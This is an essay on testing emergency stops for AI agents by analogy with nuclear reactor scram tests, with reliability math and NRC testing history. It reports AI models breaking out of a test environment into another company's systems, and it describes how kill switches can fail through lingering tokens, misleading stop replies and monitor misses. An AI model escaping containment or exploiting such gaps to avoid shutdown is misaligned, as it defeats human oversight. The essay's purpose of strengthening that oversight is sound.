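# Live shutdown tests for AI systems, on the model of reactor scram tests

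## What a scram is and what its equivalent would be for an AI system

A scram is the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, enter the core within seconds and stop it. At pressurised water reactors, the most common kind, engineers usually call this a reactor trip. The shutdown equipment sits idle nearly all the time, so operators test it on a fixed schedule. AI systems are now getting emergency stops too. Companies sell "kill switches" for AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as sending messages or moving money. A bill introduced in the US Congress in the summer of 2026 would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, as Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026).

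Should the developers and operators of AI systems test those stops in live service, or is a simulation enough? Nuclear operators mostly test a power reactor's trip system piece by piece, so that the reactor does not trip. A deliberate full shutdown from power is the exception, although many people imagine that operators test scrams this way.

### How a reactor scrams

*Reactor Protection System* (2008), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, covers one design of pressurised water reactor. In that design, four separate channels each have their own sensors for reactor power, coolant pressure, coolant temperature and several other quantities. Each channel compares its readings with fixed limits, called setpoints. Normal coolant pressure, for instance, is 2,195 pounds per square inch, and the high-pressure setpoint is 2,370. When a reading crosses its setpoint, a contact opens, a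 relay loses its current, and the channel trips.

The reactor keeps running at this point. The coils that hold the trip breakers closed lose their current only when a second channel trips. The breakers then open and cut the power to the rod drives, and the rods fall into the core. Engineers call this two-out-of-four voting. It keeps one dead channel from preventing a scram and one faulty sensor from causing one. An unneeded shutdown is called a *spurious trip*, and avoiding these is one reason for having several channels. Another, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* explains, is that operators can test one channel while the plant runs. Two unrelated faults can still trip the reactor, though, because the two channels don't have to trip for the same reason.

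Electric current holds the rods out of the core. If a channel's power supply fails, the channel trips, so many faults in this system move it towards shutdown and are immediately apparent. Operators can also scram the reactor by pressing a button.

In a boiling water reactor the rods enter from below, so gravity can't insert them. Idaho National Laboratory's *General Electric RPS System Description* describes the reactor protection system (RPS) for a design with 120 to 190 rods, each with its own tank of pressurised water. Air pressure keeps the valves on each tank shut. When two small pilot valves lose their current, the air bleeds away, the tank's valves open, and the water drives the rod upwards. The sensors belong to two trip systems, and both must trip for the rods to move. If only one trips, half of the pilot valves move but the rods stay in place, which is called a half trip.

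After a scram, radioactive decay keeps heating the core, which gives off about 6% of full power just after shutdown and as much as 1% after a day. According to the NRC's *Boiling Water Reactor (BWR) Systems*, operators remove this heat by sending steam past the turbine straight to the condenser and then, once the pressure has dropped far enough, pumping the reactor water through a separate heat exchanger. If that cooling fails, the fuel can melt even if every control rod went in correctly.

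### Why idle equipment needs tests

Safety equipment that rarely has to act can be broken for a long time before anybody finds out. A trip breaker stays closed for months, and one that has seized in that position looks exactly like a working one until there is a *demand*, an occasion when the plant really needs the shutdown. A pump that runs all day is easier to monitor because the water stops when it fails. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses the term "low demand mode" when a safety function has to act no more than about once a year.

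A *hidden fault* is a defect in a standby system that shows only when someone tests the system or needs it. In a boiling water reactor, for example, the water above each control rod's piston has to drain into a shared volume of pipework when the rod moves. Idaho National Laboratory notes that if that volume were already full, none of the rods would go in. The operators would notice nothing different in the running of the reactor beforehand, so the designers put level switches there to trip the reactor while there is still room for the water. Those switches are themselves standby equipment, so they can have hidden faults too. The HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* states that the purpose of periodic testing is "revealing dangerous undetected faults".

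What a shutdown test can reveal depends on whether it uses the real system and how much of the shutdown path it covers. A *live test* operates the real shutdown path on a system in service. A *simulated test* uses a copy, a scripted scenario, or a staging environment, which is a private duplicate of a service where engineers try things out. In a *partial test*, the operator exercises some components while the whole system keeps running. In a *full trip test*, the operator deliberately shuts the whole system down through the real path. A partial test can also be live. *Reliability modeling subsea SIS partial testing subject to delayed restoration*, a paper on safety systems on the seabed, gives the example of moving a shutdown valve only part of the way. Production continues, and the operator learns whether the valve sticks or responds late, but not whether it would close tightly at the end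 of its travel.

An ideal test would reproduce the conditions of a real demand and reveal every dangerous hidden failure. *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, lists both as assumptions of many reliability formulas. A simulated test deliberately departs from real conditions, and a partial test leaves some components untested. Even a full trip test may take place in calmer conditions than an emergency.

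### The same path for a refund agent

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle customer refunds by reading complaints, looking up orders and sending refund instructions to the payment system. The agent then starts refunding orders that never existed. The *shutdown path* is everything that must work for the retailer to stop the agent, from noticing the problem to knowing that the payments have stopped. Its stages correspond fairly well to those of a scram and the work that follows it.

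| Stage | Reactor | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Readings cross a setpoint | A monitor flags refunds that match no order |
| Alert | Channels trip and alarms sound | The monitor pages an engineer |
| Decision | Two channels agree, or an operator presses the button | The engineer or an automatic rule settles on a stop |
| Command | Breaker coils lose their current | A stop order goes to the platform that runs the agent |
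| Enforcement | Breakers open and rods enter the core | The platform ends the agent's processes or revokes its credentials |
| Confirmation | Operators check rod positions and power | Someone checks that no more money is leaving |
| Fallback | Cooling systems remove decay heat | Staff take over the open cases |
| Restart | Operators find the cause and reset the channels | Someone approves the agent's return |

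Detection is harder for the retailer than for a reactor operator. Coolant pressure has a known safe range, but a burst of refunds might be fraud, a malfunction or the ordinary result of a product recall, and stopping the agent during a recall would be a spurious trip. Monitors also miss problems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a trial of the monitoring at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run.

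Once a problem has been detected, a reactor's relays act without human judgement, but most AI stops still need a person to hear about the problem and decide. MuleSoft, a software business owned by Salesforce, sells a product that flags suspicious agents and blocks them. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, no agent goes into quarantine until a person has reviewed the flag. By default the product waits an hour before it repeats an alert about the same agent and the same kind of problem, so an engineer who misses the first alert may not get another for some time. OpenAI tightened its own procedure after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the most severe alerts now page staff, who are expected to pause the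 activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases. Thirty minutes may be reasonable for a research run, but a refund agent that makes one bad payment every ten seconds would make 180 in that time.

Hidden faults collect in the later stages. MuleSoft's product has one setting that identifies the agent to flag and another that identifies the agent to block, and the administrator must enter the same expression in both. If the two differ, the retailer can have working alerts and a working button but a block that misses the agent, and nobody would notice on an ordinary day. Okta, which sells identity management software, describes a different problem. To use its kill switch, an administrator has to manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises it. After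 that the agent can obtain no new access tokens (the digital passes that let it into other systems), but unless the administrator also revokes the tokens it already holds, they work until they expire, and the agent can keep issuing refunds after the engineer has ordered the shutdown.

For this reason, confirmation has to be a separate stage. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a command for ending one agent's session, and AWS's *Stop a running session* describes the effect as instant. *Runaway Agent Issue*, a customer's post on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes using the command on an agent stuck in a loop. The command returned an error saying that the session could not be found or had already ended. AWS's sample code treats the same error as a sign that there is nothing left to stop, but the agent was still running. It ran for about 58 minutes and cost $72.67. This is one customer's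 account of one development system, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen. But it is a clear case of a fault that stayed hidden until the stop command was needed, and that could be caught only by checking what the agent was doing instead of relying on the command's reply.

After the stop, the retailer still has customers waiting and some refunds half finished. Whatever takes over this work is the *fallback*, which here is a team of people working through a queue. The fallback corresponds to a reactor's cooling system, and a company that tests only the stop has not tested the fallback. Restarting is also risky, because an agent with no record of the refunds it has already paid may pay them again.

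### Asking the agent to stop and making it stop

The retailer could send the agent a message to issue no more refunds. This is a *cooperative stop*, which works if the model obeys the instruction. The retailer could instead revoke the agent's credentials for the payment system or end the processes it runs in. This is an *enforced stop*, imposed from outside the model. Ordinary software has long had a similar pair. Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices* describes how Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, first sends a program a request to finish up, with 30 seconds to do so by default. If the program is still running after that, Kubernetes kills it.

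A test of one kind of stop provides no evidence about the other. An agent may halt when asked in a thousand trials while the retailer's procedure for revoking credentials contains a typing error, and a successful revocation doesn't show what the agent would do if asked to stop. A retailer that relies on both has to test both, and each test should disable or ignore the other route. Otherwise an agent that complies with the request will have stopped before anyone learns whether the revocation works.

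Some stops look enforced because they don't involve asking the model to cooperate, but they still depend on the agent going quiet. The customer in the *Runaway Agent Issue* also tried deploying an update, but the platform waited for the agent to go idle before applying it, and an agent in a loop never goes idle. A shutdown that had already begun also stalled, because the platform was trying to back up the agent's files first and the agent kept writing to them.

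A falling control rod has no such dependence, and some proposals would give AI hardware the same property. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a regular message from the authorities and stop working when the message doesn't arrive, much as a reactor shuts down on a loss of current. The drawback is also familiar from reactors, because a fault in the messaging system would cause a spurious trip, possibly a very large one.

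### Who holds which switch

A reactor's operator owns the whole path from sensor to rod, but the refund agent's path runs through several companies. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the possible stops into levels, from the chips and buildings at the bottom to the software and network connections through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more owners with the technical power to carry out a stop, and they are not necessarily the AI's developer. Stops at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, an operator can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, and block one network address or many.

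The retailer can revoke the refund agent's payment credentials. The company that supplies the model can close the retailer's account, which would also stop any other agents the retailer runs on it. The cloud provider can shut down the machines, and the data centre's operator can cut the power to the building, which would also cut off every other tenant's services. Ji and colleagues conclude that broader stops tend to do more collateral damage. The *Runaway Agent Issue* describes a small example. A block on the agent's permission to call the model finally stopped it, but the block took 30 to 60 seconds to take effect and also broke every other session that shared the permission. The customer judged this unacceptable for a system in production.

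Narrow stops are therefore the natural first choice, and the easiest to test live. They are enough only while the problem stays in one known place. If a system has escaped its environment without its operator's knowledge, Ji and colleagues expect that a combination of broader stops may be necessary, with more coordination between owners. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, drew much the same distinction when he told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" and a global one is close to impossible.

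Ji and colleagues advise that anyone ordering a stop should first know where the incident originates, which action would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. The retailer can rehearse all of this for its own payment credentials, though some refunds would be late. It cannot switch off the data centre as a test, and a successful test of its own credentials does not show that the cloud provider would respond to a call.

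## What nuclear plants test at power and what they avoid

Every US power reactor has its own technical specifications, a document that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues and the operator must follow by law. Much of it is a schedule of tests. *Technical Specification Surveillance Requirement Frequency Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nguyen and Kitzmiller, 2016) gives intervals that range from a few hours to ten years.

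The timetable depends on a design rule. Criterion 21 in Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50, the federal regulation on licensing reactors, requires protection systems that operators can test while the reactor is running. The accompanying guidance adds that the tests should not adversely affect the plant's operation, according to the NRC staff's summary in *Issue 120*, an analysis of plants that had trouble complying. A design that needed a full shutdown for every test would not meet that condition, so designers made it possible to operate most of the shutdown path for real while the reactor runs, but not all of it at once.

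### The standard timetable

The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) are the current model text for pressurised water reactors designed by Westinghouse, a US manufacturer. These are the main tests on the path from sensor to control rod.

| Test | What operators do | Standard interval | State of the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel check | Compare channels that measure the same quantity | 12 hours | Running |
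| Heat balance | Compare the neutron detectors' power reading with the heat the plant produces | 24 hours | Running |
| Trip breaker test | Open one breaker for real | 62 days, alternating between trains | Running |
| Logic test | Feed combinations of trip signals into the voting electronics | 92 days, alternating between trains | Running |
| Rod movement | Move each withdrawn rod at least ten steps | 92 days | Running |
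| Channel operational test | Inject a signal close to the sensor | 184 days | Running |
| Calibration | Adjust a whole channel against known values | 18 months | Usually shut down |
| Manual trip test | Check the control-room switches and their circuits | 18 months | Shut down |
| Response time | Time the signal from sensor to rod drive | 18 months, alternating between trains | Shut down |
| Rod drop | Let each rod fall from the top and time it | After each removal of the reactor's lid | Hot, before restart |

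These plants have two trains, each a complete set of voting electronics with its own trip breaker. Operators open one trip breaker every 62 days, alternating between trains, so each breaker is opened every 124 days. The NRC also lets plants run a test late by up to a quarter of its interval. The *Technical Requirements Manual* for Seabrook Station, a plant in New Hampshire, has the same allowance but tells staff not to use it repeatedly just for convenience.

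The tests that plants run most often are the least thorough. In a channel check, an operator compares one pressure sensor's reading with those of the other pressure sensors. This reveals a sensor that has drifted, but it won't reveal one stuck at the normal value until the pressure changes.

In the channel operational test, technicians take one channel out of service, replace the sensor's signal with their own, and check that the channel trips at the right value. For the logic test, a semi-automatic tester tries every possible combination of inputs for each protection function, while a bypass keeps the tested train's output from tripping the plant.

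Moving a control rod ten steps shows that it isn't stuck where it is, but not that it would fall freely the rest of the way.

### How operators open a trip breaker without tripping the reactor

A reactor has different sensors for different kinds of trouble, but all the automatic trips depend on the same breakers. The NRC's *Issue 115* lists the breakers' mechanical parts as common to every trip function. The two breakers are in series on the line that feeds the rod drives, so opening either one drops the rods. That makes a scram more reliable, but simply opening a breaker to test it would shut down the plant.

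Westinghouse's solution was to connect a bypass breaker in parallel with each trip breaker. The NRC's *Technical Specifications for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 4.3* (1985), a letter to the owners of all Westinghouse plants, sets out how operators use it. In outline, a test of breaker A goes like this:

1. The bypass breaker for A normally sits disconnected. Technicians move it to a test position and trip it with a local switch, to make sure that it can open.
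2. They connect the bypass breaker and close it. Current can now reach the rod drives either through breaker A or around it.
3. They trip breaker A using only its undervoltage coil, which opens the breaker when the coil loses its voltage. The breaker really opens, but current flows through the bypass and the rods stay up.
4. They close breaker A and trip it again using only its shunt coil, a second device that opens the breaker when the coil receives power.
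5. They close breaker A, open the bypass breaker and disconnect it.

Train B protects the reactor in the meantime. If a real shutdown signal arrives, train B opens its own breaker. It also trips the bypass breaker around train A, because each bypass breaker is wired to the opposite train. Putting both trains in test at once trips the reactor, according to the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005).

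Steps 3 and 4 test the coils separately because either one can open the breaker alone. If technicians used both together, the breaker would open even if one coil had failed. The NRC asked for separate tests after both trip breakers at the Salem 1 plant failed to open on automatic signals in February 1983. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes that failure to poor maintenance of the undervoltage devices. If one coil fails its test, the plant may keep running for 48 hours while technicians repair it, since the same procedure has just shown that the other coil works.

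This is a live test and also a partial one, since no rod falls.

The bypass can also defeat a scram, so the rules restrict its use. The NRC allows a train to stay in bypass for testing for no more than four hours, and only if the other train works. If two breaker tests in every 124 days each took the full four hours, the plant would rely on a single train for eight hours, or about 0.3% of the time. Plants must also indicate automatically when a safety system is in bypass, a requirement that the NRC (1997) lists as part of its action plan after the Three Mile Island accident.

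The retailer with the refund agent could copy this arrangement by giving the agent two sets of payment credentials and actually revoking one while refunds continued on the other. But it would need to copy the restrictions too, because if an engineer forgot about the second set, the next emergency stop would revoke only the first and the agent would keep paying refunds.

### How the partial tests fit together

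None of these tests covers the whole path from a sensor to a falling rod, so each should overlap with the next. The channel operational test starts as close to the sensor as practical and ends with the channel's trip signal. The logic test starts with combinations of those signals and at least checks the electrical continuity of the devices the logic drives. The breaker test covers those devices, and the rod drop test covers what happens after the rods lose current.

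The timing rules divide a scram into two consecutive parts. The NRC measures response time from the moment a reading passes its setpoint until the coils that grip the rods lose their voltage. Rod drop time runs from when that voltage begins to decay until the rod reaches the dashpot, a section near the bottom that slows its fall.

Seabrook Station allows half a second of response time for a trip on high neutron readings and two seconds for one on high pressure. The NRC's standard limit for the control rods to fall is 2.2 seconds. Adding these gives a maximum scram time of about 2.7 seconds for high neutron readings and 4.2 seconds for high pressure, but the response and the fall are measured separately.

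Plants test some parts of the path less fully or less often. A relay can have several contacts, and the NRC accepts a test in which only one of them changes state, because other tests cover the rest at least once per refuelling. Response time tests leave out the neutron detectors, since technicians can't easily produce a suitable input for them. For some other sensors, plants may use response times from historical records or the manufacturer instead of measuring them. Plants have no at-power test for the automatic trip of a bypass breaker, so operators check it about every 18 months.

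Overlapping tests also depend on the parts staying the same between tests. A successful logic test in March and a successful breaker test in April are evidence about the whole path only if nobody changed the connection in between. A reactor's wiring seldom changes without a formal procedure, but a software company may change its agent, the agent's permissions and the underlying platform several times in a week. It would have to repeat the relevant tests after each change or accept that the parts may no longer work together.

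### What waits until the reactor is shut down

Operators leave some tests for an outage because doing them at power could disrupt the plant's operation. The NRC gives this reason for scheduling some calibrations during outages. Response-time tests also have to wait because they require using equipment that can't operate while the plant is running normally.

The rod drop test comes closest to a real scram. Operators do it each time the reactor's lid has been removed, normally for refuelling, before they restart the chain reaction. The coolant must be at 500°F (260°C) or hotter, with all the main coolant pumps running, so the reactor's actual rods fall through hot, moving water much as they would in an emergency. The plant is not generating electricity at that point, so the test doesn't interrupt production.

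Some outage tests are less realistic. Under the NRC's 1985 letter, technicians can test the manual trip switches without opening a breaker, by measuring the voltage at the breaker's terminals. They first have to block the automatic signal to the shunt coil, and they may have to remove an indicator light that would interfere with the reading. Both changes make the result easier to interpret, but technicians have to remember to undo them.

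### Boiling water and CANDU reactors

Because the rods in a boiling water reactor have separate drives, operators can scram one rod while the others stay in place. They time its movement and then withdraw it. Operators normally time every rod after a refuelling outage and a sample at intervals after that. In a simpler test, they move a rod by one notch. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Model Application Concerning Technical Specification Improvement* (2007) offered plants a standard way to apply to change how often they do this simpler test.

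Scramming one rod reveals more about that rod than moving it ten steps, because the emergency drive moves it its full length. But a single-rod test could miss a fault that appears only when all the rods move together. For example, the shared pipework that receives water from the drives might have room for the water from one drive but not from all of them. This would be a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several redundant parts at once, and a long series of successful single-rod tests would not rule it out.

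Canada's CANDU reactors have two independent shutdown systems. One drops rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into the heavy water around the fuel. Either can stop the reactor on its own. Each system has three channels and acts only when at least two signal a shutdown, so operators can test one channel at a time with the reactor at power. Opening a single channel's injection valves does not release the liquid.

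Canadian operators also have a target that each shutdown system be unavailable for no more than a thousandth of the time, or just under nine hours a year. Regular tests help show whether they meet it, but a test that takes part of a system out of service uses up some of the allowed time.

### Why operators now test less often

In the early 1980s, operators of Westinghouse plants tested their instrument channels every month. In February 1983 the plants' owners sent the NRC a report, WCAP-10271, proposing quarterly tests instead. They also wanted more time for tests and repairs, and a change in how technicians set up a channel for testing.

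Until then, technicians had put the channel into its tripped state. That counted as one of the two votes needed for a scram, so a single false signal from any other channel would trip the reactor. When the channel is bypassed instead, it doesn't count as a vote. A scram then requires votes from two of the remaining three channels, so a single false signal can't trip the reactor.

According to the NRC's *Issue 112*, the owners estimated that the changes would raise the chance of the trip system failing on demand by about 4 in 10 million. They also estimated that failures to scram would cause 5 more core melts per 100 million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), while unneeded trips would lead to 7 fewer. An unneeded trip carries some risk because the cooling that must follow it can fail.

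On these figures, less testing would prevent 2 core melts per 100 million reactor-years. Westinghouse's 61 reactors had an average of 26 years left to run, or about 1,600 reactor-years in all, so less testing would be expected to prevent about 0.00003 of a core melt across the whole fleet. It is uncertain whether less testing would help or harm safety, because the net benefit would disappear if the gain from fewer unneeded trips were 30% smaller than the owners estimated.

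The NRC accepted the owners' report, with limitations, in February 1985. Its staff later concluded that the risk would essentially stay the same. The saving was about 2,040 hours of work per reactor each year, or $160 million across the industry.

This reasoning applies to an AI service only if unneeded stops are also dangerous. For the refund agent, a false alarm mostly delays refunds, so the retailer can't claim that testing less makes anybody safer, though it can still argue that tests cost money. The reactor owners' argument fits better for AI systems whose sudden shutdown would harm people.

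*Issue 120* dealt with some older reactors that already tested certain relays less often than other plants did. In 1985 the NRC's staff noticed that operators of these reactors could not test the relays at power and had to wait for an outage, typically every 18 months. Operators elsewhere could test theirs every six months. The NRC counted 42 such reactors and assumed that the problem affected about 20% of the relays in their trip systems.

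The staff used failure data from another plant, Arkansas Nuclear One's second unit. The probability of a relay failing on demand was 0.00072 with six-month tests and 0.0022 with 18-month tests. Tripling the interval roughly tripled the probability, as expected if faults occur at random and stay hidden until the next test.

The effect on a whole trip system was much smaller, because redundancy covers for many single failures. The analysis used one reactor of each type as a model:

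| Model reactor | Failures per million demands, all relays tested every 6 months | Failures per million demands, some relays tested every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Oconee 3 (pressurised water) | 26 | 29.6 |
| Grand Gulf 1 (boiling water) | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The staff estimated that more frequent tests would prevent roughly one core melt per million reactor-years, at a cost of about $300,000 per plant. That benefit is about 50 times larger than the net change in *Issue 112*, and the staff called the potential reduction in risk significant. Yet the NRC closed the matter in 1993 with no new requirements. Its reasons included possible interactions between tests at power and other systems, as well as human error and the loss of redundancy during the tests. The analysis doesn't quantify these harms, so it doesn't show whether they outweigh the benefit.

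The intervals between tests kept getting longer. By March 2004 the NRC had changed the channel tests in its standard text from quarterly to every 184 days. It justified the intervals for trip breakers and voting logic with a Westinghouse study from October 2000. The NRC (2015) later summarised an industry proposal to keep trip breakers in bypass for longer during tests.

Plants can now set most test intervals themselves. Nguyen and Kitzmiller, two Westinghouse engineers, describe a voluntary scheme that keeps the test methods in the technical specifications but moves the intervals to a programme the operator controls. The operator can then change an interval without asking the NRC if it follows an approved procedure. The intervals in the standard timetable are therefore defaults, and a particular plant may use others.

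The procedure starts with the plant's risk model, a calculation of how combinations of failures could lead to core damage. Analysts put the longer interval into the model and see how much it raises the estimated frequencies of core damage and of large early releases of radioactivity. If the model doesn't cover the equipment, they can use a deliberately pessimistic calculation, but the increases must then stay below 1 in 10 million per year for core damage and 1 in 100 million per year for large early releases.

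For equipment in the model, the operator also repeats the calculation with failure probabilities three times higher, including the probability of common-cause failures. A panel reviews the results, and the operator keeps monitoring the equipment after the change. Even if the repeat calculation gives a bad result, the operator may still go ahead with the extension if the main calculation is within the limits and the panel has other grounds for confidence.

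Operators can do this because they have decades of failure data for relays, valves and breakers. A retailer that has tried its agent's emergency stop twice has no failure rate to put into such a model. The nuclear industry's move to longer test intervals therefore gives the retailer little reason to start with long ones.

### Do operators routinely trip running reactors?

Nuclear plants mostly avoid shutting down a running reactor as a test. At a Westinghouse plant on the standard timetable, operators open a real trip breaker about six times a year with the reactor at power, while a bypass keeps the reactor running. People who describe live reactor trips as routine tests may be thinking of this breaker test.

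Operators do trip whole power reactors on purpose, usually when a stop causes little disruption. Before a new plant enters regular service, they raise its power in stages and trip the turbine or the reactor at some of those stages to check that the whole plant responds as its designers calculated. They may also finish a planned shutdown with a manual scram. At Browns Ferry 3 in June 1980, for instance, operators scrammed the reactor from about 30% power during what the NRC described as a routine shutdown.

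Many research reactors run for a few hours at a time and supply no electricity to the grid, so a full scram is much less disruptive than at a power plant and can be part of the ordinary checks before or after a day's run.

Similarly, when an AI company takes an agent out of service for an update, it can use the emergency stop to do so and then check that the agent's activity has ended.

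## Reliability theory: how often to test and when testing does harm

The retailer has no failure records for its refund agent's emergency stop, so it can't calculate exactly how often to test it. But reliability engineers use a simple model that shows what the right test interval depends on, and how far off the inputs can be before it matters. All the figures for AI systems in this section are illustrative.

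### The best interval in the simplest case

Suppose that hidden faults appear in a shutdown path at a constant rate r and that the operator tests the path at a regular interval T. Each test reveals any fault, and the operator repairs it at once. Just after a test, then, the path works. At a time t after the test, the probability that it has a fault is 1 − e^(−rt), which is close to rt while rt is small. So the probability rises in nearly a straight line from zero to rT, and the next test brings it back to zero. Its average is half the peak:

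average unavailability ≈ rT/2

*Unavailability* is the share of the time during which the path would fail if someone needed it. If the retailer's path develops a hidden fault once every two years on average (r = 0.5 a year), monthly tests give an unavailability of about 2.1%. Testing twice as often would halve this figure, so by this formula the retailer should test as often as it can.

But the tests themselves take time. If each one puts the path out of service for a time d, the path is out of service for a further d/T of the time:

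average unavailability ≈ rT/2 + d/T

A longer interval gives hidden faults more time but loses less time to tests. The sum is lowest where its derivative, r/2 − d/T², equals zero, which gives

best T = √(2d/r)

For r = 0.5 a year and d = 1 hour, the best interval is about 8 days.

| Test interval | Unavailable because of hidden faults | Unavailable because of tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.07% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
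| 8 days | 0.55% | 0.52% | 1.1% |
| 30 days | 2.1% | 0.14% | 2.2% |
| 90 days | 6.2% | 0.05% | 6.2% |

Daily tests would leave the retailer worse protected than monthly ones.

Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981), in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, a report for the NRC, derived the same formula and found that an operator loses little by missing the best interval. For a component with one fault per 10,000 hours and ten-hour tests, the best interval is 447 hours, but any interval from 287 to 697 hours raises unavailability by no more than 10%. Testing at half or twice the best interval raises it by 25%.

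That helps an operator with poor data. Lofgren and colleagues give an example in which the true fault rate could be about three times higher or lower than the estimate. The best interval is then between five weeks and four months, which at least rules out testing daily or yearly.

The time d counts only if the path can't respond during the test. If the operator can break off a test and restore the path, Lofgren and colleagues multiply d by the probability that the attempt fails. A retailer that succeeds nine times in ten would have an effective d of six minutes, and its best test interval would fall to two and a half days. In a successful full trip test, d is close to zero, because a stopped agent can't issue bad refunds. The main cost of such a test is lost service, so the calculation has to include money.

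### Adding the cost of tests and failures

Let C be the cost of one test, F the cost of a failed demand, and m the rate at which demands arrive. Tests cost C/T a year. Failed demands cost m × F × rT/2 a year on average, since a demand fails only if it arrives while the path has a fault. The total is lowest when

best T = √(2C/(r m F))

Suppose that a large AI service loses $50,000 in each full trip test, that a failed emergency stop would cost $100 million, and that the operator expects to need the stop once in ten years (m = 0.1 a year). With r = 0.5 a year as before, the best interval is about 52 days. The operator would then spend about $350,000 a year on tests and expect to lose the same amount to failed stops. Testing either weekly or yearly would raise the total to about $2.6 million a year.

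The test interval depends only on the ratios, so a small retailer whose tests cost $100, whose failed stops cost $40,000 and who needs the stop every two years would also get an interval of 52 days.

F and m are the hardest inputs to estimate, but the square root reduces the effect of errors. An operator who estimates F at a quarter of its true value will test half as often as it should, and its total costs will be 25% above the minimum. An operator unwilling to put a price on the harm can set a limit on unavailability instead, as Canadian reactor operators do. To ensure that hidden faults are present less than 1% of the time when r = 0.5 a year, it would have to test at least every 15 days.

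The model works only if tests come much more often than demands. Otherwise, a real emergency will often expose a fault before a test does. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* gives a rule of thumb: the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. For the large AI service, the product is 0.014.

### Coverage, and the faults that partial tests miss

So far we have assumed that every test reveals every fault. *Test coverage* is the share of possible hidden faults that a test would reveal, and for a partial test it can be well below 100%. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) represents coverage as a fixed proportion of each component's failure rate. Partial tests limit how long the faults they can reveal stay hidden, while the other faults stay hidden until a full test.

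In a partial-stroke test of an emergency shutdown valve, process plant operators typically move the valve by 10% to 20% of its travel, according to Control Engineering's *Understand partial-stroke testing*.

HSE works through an invented valve with these failure rates:

| Failure | Rate per year | Does a partial-stroke test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The solenoid that releases the valve doesn't vent | 0.005 | Yes |
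| The valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| The valve doesn't close fully, or leaks | 0.001 | No |
| Other, unknown | 0.006 | No |

If the plant tests the valve only during its shutdown every four years, the valve's average unavailability is 0.032. Adding a partial-stroke test every three months reduces this to 0.015. Running the partial test every hour would only reduce it to about 0.014, because the faults that partial tests miss could still go undetected for up to four years.

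How many failures a valve test finds depends on the test conditions as well as how far the valve moves. According to figures in Process Industry Informer, partial-stroke tests of shutdown valves reveal 60% of dangerous hidden failures. Adding a full-stroke test raises this only to 70%, but adding another full-stroke test under operating conditions raises it to 90%, leaving 10% undetected. These figures give some support for live tests over simulated ones, at least for equipment that has to work against real pressure and flow.

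Now suppose that the retailer runs a weekly partial test that reveals 80% of the faults in its shutdown path, and a full trip test once a year that reveals the rest. With r = 0.5 a year, and ignoring the time that tests take, the unavailability is

0.8 × 0.5 × (1/52)/2 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 1/2 ≈ 0.4% + 5.0% = 5.4%

More than 90% of this total comes from the 20% of faults that the weekly partial test can't detect. Running it daily would only reduce the total to 5.1%. Running the full trip test every quarter would reduce it to 1.6% but cause three more interruptions a year.

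A retailer that never ran a full trip test would see a long series of successful weekly tests while the other faults accumulated. After three years, the probability that the path had at least one of those faults would be about 26%.

### Why a second stop route helps less than it seems to

If two stop routes each fail 2% of the time and their faults are independent, they fail together only 0.04% of the time. But if one fault in ten disables both routes, they fail together about 0.23% of the time, nearly six times as often.

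These are common-cause failures, such as full drain pipework that would keep all the control rods in a boiling water reactor from inserting. The NRC's definition also includes components with a shared defect that would have made them fail if they had been needed, so a common-cause failure can exist for years without any visible problem.

Eide, Calley and colleagues (1999), in *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Unavailability, 1984–1995*, reviewed about 15,000 reports covering twelve years at 53 US plants and found about 1,000 relevant component failures. For one common design, they estimated that the automatic scram would fail 22 times in a million demands, and that common-cause failures accounted for 95% of this.

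The estimated probability that one trip breaker fails to open for mechanical or electrical reasons is 37 in a million. If two breakers failed independently, both would fail about once in 700 million demands. The estimated probability that both fail from a common cause is 1.6 in a million, more than a thousand times higher.

This estimate is uncertain. Eide and colleagues saw very few cases in which one cause completely disabled every component in a group, so they extrapolated from partial failures. They warn that their statistical assumptions can significantly change the result.

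In the same study, counting on the operators to press the manual scram button cuts the estimated failure probability from 22 to 5.4 in a million. The button helps because its signal doesn't pass through the two electronic cards that carry the automatic trip signal to the breakers, which were the source of much of the estimated risk.

The retailer might have an automatic rule and an engineer's button that both look up the agent in the same register. If the entry is wrong, neither will stop the agent, and a third button that uses the register won't either. A route that goes straight to the payment system would be more useful than a third button. Digital equipment often has this problem because every copy of a program contains the same bugs. The NRC names common-cause failure among the main difficulties in assessing digital reactor controls.

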